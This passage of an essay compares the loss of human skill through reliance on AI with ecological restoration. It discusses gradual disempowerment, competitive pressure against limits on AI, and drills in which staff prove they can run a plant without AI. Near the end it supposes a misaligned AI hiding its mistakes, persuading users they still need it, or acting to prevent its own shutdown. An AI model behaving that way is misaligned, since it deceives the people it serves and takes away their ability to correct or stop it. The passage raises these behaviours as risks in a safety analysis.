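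If people keep relying on AI as before, a rebuilding effort alone will probably fade. After most fish removals with long records, the water was murky again within ten years. Under Battu's equation, if a completely unused capacity halves every year, a fully retrained team that kept using AI for everything would lose half its capacity in under two years. Skills have also faded in practice. The beginners in microsurgery were slower a year after their training, and in 19 of GAO's 24 group discussions, naval officers described trouble applying their training, partly because of long gaps before they could use it. This lesson deserves fairly high confidence because it holds whether or not there are two stable states.

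Surviving experts are worth protecting for much the same reason. Pondweed in Müggelsee spread from the few stands that had survived, while researchers at Cedar Creek had to sow the missing species. In Lambiotte's model, an expert's skill counts for much less once they work with AI. A firm that keeps its experts but has them do everything with AI may therefore lose most of the benefit of keeping them.

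Experts may also disappear before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, which makes the takeover more likely. Confidence in this lesson is fairly high for organisations, because they need someone to teach the next generation.

Finally, restoration fails if people can't lower the pressure. Zwemlust turned murky again under its high nutrient load even after managers had removed every fish, and reef managers can replant coral but can't cool the sea. This lesson has the strongest ecological support of any here. With AI, competition may be the hardest pressure to lower.

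### When competition keeps the pressure high

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states depend on human work. Workers in the United States have received around 60% of national output for over a century. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive, whereas states that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, firms and governments would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

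Competition would drive the change, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that hands decisions to AI, and a state may fear falling behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and if only some countries adopt limits, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. Some remedies also replace one problem with another. For example, if the state supports citizens whose work AI has replaced, they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

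This reasoning could fail in places. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stopped while AI still needed skilled people beside it, firms would have a reason to keep training them.

Keeping human skill may also not always put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. If the loss of skill matters mainly when conditions change, as in Battu's model, a firm that kept its skills could outcompete others in an unstable market. But the same model gives a reason not to leave this to the market. In it, each firm adopts more AI than would be best for society because part of the benefit of a skilled workforce goes to other people, for example through mentoring and shared knowledge.

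A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of obeying it. If a regulator required all airlines to give their pilots the same hours of manual flying, no airline would lose business to a less careful domestic rival. No regulator has that power over states, so they would need a treaty and some way to check compliance. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Until someone does, protecting experts may be like protecting adult corals in a warming sea, which leaves something to recover from but doesn't lower the pressure.

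### Proving that people can take over

Some writers on AI safety propose a test that organisations could adopt without waiting for a treaty. Many safety plans assume that staff will switch to manual control if the AI fails. Under the proposal, a chemical plant would have to prove that its staff can do this before AI took over routine operation, for instance by having its crew run the plant for 72 hours without AI. Most plants have separate safety systems that shut them down if pressure or temperature rises too far, so the test would check whether people can keep the plant running, or restart it safely, without the AI's advice.

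The company would decide in advance what triggers a handover, such as faulty sensor data, erratic control or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. It would name the people who may switch the AI off without asking permission. It would time real crews against a target, perhaps stable manual control within 30 minutes. After an outage, the AI would return at first only as an adviser, while people kept running the plant.

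The Navy's experience supports testing ability directly. In one of GAO's discussion groups, officers said they had qualified to take charge of a bridge without having stood watch at sea. All 164 officers tested in 2018 held that qualification, but inspectors had concerns about more than 80% of them. A rule that a human must be in charge can fail in the same way if the human has the authority but lacks the skill.

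Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures by having staff go back to paper charts and orders. Such drills can expose gaps, such as a missing form or a nurse who has never worked on paper, but an occasional drill may not be enough to maintain a difficult skill. Crews can also prepare for a drill they know is coming, so unannounced drills with unfamiliar faults would be a better test, though they would cost more. Even a plant that passed would have shown only that it could manage without AI for three days, not permanently.

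### Where the comparison breaks down

The people who drained Zwemlust worked on the lake from outside, with pumps, money and knowledge that did not depend on the state of its water. A society that depends on AI has to restore itself with whatever ability it has left. A single firm can hire retired experts or learn from a competitor, and the Navy still had good ship-drivers to teach the others. If every country had handed the same work to AI, there would be nobody left to learn from. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the loss of human influence could damage the means by which societies usually correct their mistakes.

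On the other hand, people can anticipate problems, unlike the plants in a lake. They can write a skill down, film it, pay someone to practise it and pass laws to protect it. They may also be able to use AI in the recovery. An AI tutor might teach a skill that AI had displaced, whereas extra phosphorus will not bring back a lake's plants.

Skills may also return much faster than ecosystems. The microsurgery beginners recovered their speed in one repeat attempt, while lakes commonly take 10 to 15 years to settle after a cut in phosphorus. Institutions recover more slowly than individuals because they have to rebuild courses and wait for trainees to become senior staff. The Navy's estimate of 16 years is close to the time a lake takes. Forecasts for one worker and for a hospital system could therefore differ by a decade or more, even if both had lost the same skill.

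AI tools may also become better and cheaper while people try to recover from depending on them, whereas phosphorus does not become more useful to algae over time. That would make unaided work harder to justify, so a level of AI use that a firm could safely return to in one year might be out of reach a few years later.

The largest difference is that an AI system could oppose the restoration, whereas a lake does not respond to the restorer's plans. Researchers worry about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a system might hide its mistakes, persuade its users that they still need it or act to prevent a shutdown. Gradual disempowerment does not require misaligned AI, since firms that profit from dependence can lobby against limits themselves. But if the AI were misaligned, the ecological record would make recovery look easier than it is, because nothing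 in it measures how hard it is to restore a system that works against the people trying to change it.
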